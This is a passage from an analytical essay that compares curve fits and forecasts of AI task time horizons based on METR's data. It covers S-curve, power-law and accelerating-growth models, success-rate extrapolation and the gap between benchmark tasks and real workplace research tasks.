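| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
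| Accelerating quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| S-curve | Almost never | Almost never |

The first three curves differ by less than a year on the first milestone and by two and a half years on the second. The analyst also tried a curve that reaches infinity on a definite date. The estimate of that date hardly moved from the analyst's initial assumption, so the data contained almost no information about it.

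The months in the table are probably calendar months. The straight line corresponds to a doubling time of 4.3 months. At that rate, horizons would grow from about five hours in November 2025, with Claude Opus 4.5, to a working month (167 hours) in September 2027 and a calendar month (730 hours) in mid-2028. Only the mid-2028 date falls within the interval.

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) make the case for a slowdown. They fitted an S-curve to METR's horizons in minutes, whereas METR had fitted a straight line to the logarithms of those horizons. An S-curve grows fastest at its inflection point, halfway to its ceiling, and they dated that point to 6 June 2025. Their curve's squared error was less than a tenth that of METR's exponential.

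Much of this result comes from fitting the curve in minutes. Doubling GPT-4's horizon from 4 minutes to 8 adds only 16 to the squared error, while missing GPT-5's horizon of 137 minutes by just 10% adds 188. The fit therefore depends almost entirely on the last few models, and over such a short period an exponential, a straight line and the middle of an S-curve look much alike.

Their second proposal has a more interesting rationale. It splits the horizon into two factors:

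horizon = constant × base ability × (1 + γ × reasoning)

Base ability comes from the initial training, and reasoning comes from the later training that began with o1. Each follows its own S-curve. Ge and colleagues prove that a product of S-curves with evenly spaced inflection points grows roughly exponentially, though at a declining rate, until the last inflection point and then levels off. On this account, exponential growth lasts only as long as a new technology takes over when the previous one fades. The fit put the inflection point of base ability in November 2024 and that of reasoning in June 2026. The fitted model's forecast stays close to METR's until about 3 July 2026 and then flattens.

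Later measurements count against both curves. The single S-curve passes its halfway point between o3's horizon of 110 minutes and GPT-5's of 137, so its ceiling is about four hours, which Claude Opus 4.5 had already passed. For the two-part curve, extending GPT-5's horizon at METR's long-run doubling time gives about seven hours in early July 2026. From the middle of its S-curve, reasoning can only double, so the ceiling should be around 15 hours, well short of a working week.

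The new results don't rule out an S-curve, since one with a later inflection point would fit them too. Ge and colleagues consider continued exponential growth plausible and wanted mainly to show how fragile such forecasts are. They make the useful prediction that growth needs a new breakthrough whenever the gains from the latest one run out. The reasoning models of 2024 fit that pattern, and a forecaster who extends the line to 2028 is assuming either at least one more breakthrough or plenty of room for improvement in current methods.

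Growth could also be faster than exponential. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, described a rapid version in its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*. One simple way to model such growth is to make each doubling of the horizon take 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes T months, then n doublings take

T × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1

months. Starting from a 40-hour horizon and a first doubling of 3.6 months, the two kinds of growth compare as follows:

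| Horizon | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% faster |
|---|---|---|
| One working year (2,000 hours) | 20 months | 16 months |
| 125 working years | 45 months | 27 months |
| Infinite | Never | 36 months |

A model with an infinite horizon would succeed at least half the time on tasks of any length, and it could do so with finite ability.

The evidence for accelerating growth is mixed. Neither METR's horizons nor the public ECI clearly sped up during 2026. According to Naam, models in *AI 2027*'s fast scenario should by now complete tasks that take people months, far longer than the working week METR measured. However, thezvi interprets METR's report on Anthropic as putting the speed of AI research several months ahead of the scenario. Faster research could still make the line steeper later, once its results reach public models.

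### Tasks that take months

The conversion from ability to hours has worked up to about 40 hours, but the October 2028 forecast needs it to work at 1,900, which METR's suite can't test. METR (2026) called even the enlarged suite nearly saturated in its February progress report. Claude Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of its 19 software tasks longer than 8 hours at least once. The November update added longer tasks, but measuring how long people take on them is expensive. A statistician who works with METR recalled, in the discussion under *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, that only about 5 of the 30 longest tasks in the earlier suite had times from people who had completed them. The other times were estimates, which can easily be wrong by a factor of three.

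Cotra doubts that the concept of a time horizon will still apply to tasks this long. A one-hour debugging task is hard to divide among several workers because each step depends on everything before it. A month of software work splits more easily, and teams always break up projects that take years. There may therefore be very few year-long tasks in the sense that fixing a simple bug is an hour-long task. In the extreme case, agents that reliably complete 80-hour tasks could make steady progress on a project of any size, with some acting as managers and the rest as workers.

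In IRT terms, difficulty would then stop rising with human time beyond about 80 hours. Once a model's ability passed that level, its horizon would rise sharply, as it does where difficulty is flat between 2 and 30 minutes, but with no upper limit.

Cotra thinks the extreme case probably won't hold, because workers on a long project benefit from understanding the whole of it. Dividing a six-month project cleanly enough for workers without that understanding might take two months. If coordination gets harder as projects grow, difficulty could rise faster than the formula assumes, and horizons would lag behind ability. Cotra's colleague has proposed measuring long tasks by the calendar time a large team would need, which would partly account for how well the tasks can be divided.

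The conversion also changes with the kind of task. In a January note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) reports that horizons for mathematics are similar to those for software, but horizons for using a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models interpret images poorly. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes. A gap of 40 to 100 times equals five to seven doublings, so even if the horizon for visual computer use doubled every 3.6 months, as it does for software, it would reach any given task length about two years later than the software horizon.

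### High success rates

A 50% success rate is too low for most uses. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, makes this complaint and points out that nobody has data on task lengths at success rates of 95% or 99%. METR's equation does give values for them. With the typical slope of 0.86 and a 50% horizon of 40 hours, they are:

| Success rate | Task length | Delay at a 3.6-month doubling time |
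|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 hours | |
| 80% | 8 hours | 8 months |
| 95% | 1.3 hours | 18 months |
| 99% | 11 minutes | 28 months |

The delay is the time until models handle 40-hour tasks at the stated success rate. The last row is close to guesswork. The Weibull curve's 99% horizon is 20 times shorter, which adds about 16 months to the delay.

Analysts disagree even about the 80% horizon, which is much closer to the data. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* separates success on a task of average difficulty for its length from success on a randomly chosen task of that length. The 50% horizon is the same under both definitions, but the 80% horizon is much shorter for random tasks because the very hard ones lower the average success rate. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the 80% horizon was 21 minutes on tasks of average difficulty and less than one minute on random tasks, while METR's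 own figure was about 15 minutes.

METR staff replied that their curve already allows for most of this variation, because they fit it to all the tasks of each length together. The statistician had also built a model for random tasks, and its 80% horizons for recent AI models were about twice as long as METR's. He suspected that the re-analysis had treated errors in the estimated human times as real differences in difficulty. This is plausible, because the analyst had no separate measure of those errors. If the shorter horizons are nevertheless correct, AI models will reach 80% success on month-long tasks 11 to 20 months later than the figures for tasks of average difficulty imply, depending on the curve.

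### Benchmark tasks and real research work

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* argues that even the 80% figures are easy to overinterpret, because many of METR's tasks are unlike real work. Naam has tried to measure the gap, and estimates that models succeed 80% of the time on research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about 9 minutes at Google. His OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. Task lengths estimated from ECI scores are 33 times as long for OpenAI, at about 9 hours, and 41 times as long for Google.

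Part of the gap probably arises because METR's times come from people who are new to the task. Naam grants that experts in the particular field can be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's time estimates refer to researchers who know the code, the 5- to 18-fold difference that METR found between contractors and maintainers would by itself reduce a 33-fold gap to about 2- to 7-fold.

A constant gap would delay the forecast without changing its slope. A factor of 33 is five doublings, so the delay would be about a year and a half at METR's latest pace. Naam argues that the gap is growing, which would be more serious. OpenAI's published success rates support his claim at 80% success but only weakly at 50%. In the rough fit to its two groups of longer tasks, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months between March and October, while the 80% horizon barely moved. At those rates, the gap to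 METR's trend would roughly double each year at 50% success and grow about sevenfold at 80%, though the sevenfold estimate is very uncertain.

The best reply to Naam is that researchers change what they delegate as agents improve, as OpenAI warns about its own data. Suppose that in June researchers delegate only routine one-hour tasks, and the agent completes 80% of them. By October it completes 90% of routine tasks, so researchers also start giving it difficult ones, and it completes half of those. If half of the tasks are now difficult, its overall success rate falls to 70%, even though the agent has improved. In September OpenAI reported that its agents were taking on increasingly complex tasks, so some such effect is likely. Its size is unknown, because sorting tasks by length does not separate the routine from the difficult. Testing each new model on the same set of real tasks would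 show whether the agents are improving.

The ECI's fit uses neither release dates nor task lengths, although Naam also describes the index as designed to reflect exponential growth in capabilities. The rule of thumb that 5 points equal one doubling is an observation about METR's tasks, and it could fail on other work even if the index is sound.

The ability of 4.4 forecast for 2028 converts to a time horizon of 48 working weeks at 50% success on tasks like METR's. At 80% success, assuming the typical slope, it falls to about 10 weeks. If the 33-fold gap between benchmark and workplace stays the same, that becomes about 12 hours for research tasks inside a company like OpenAI.
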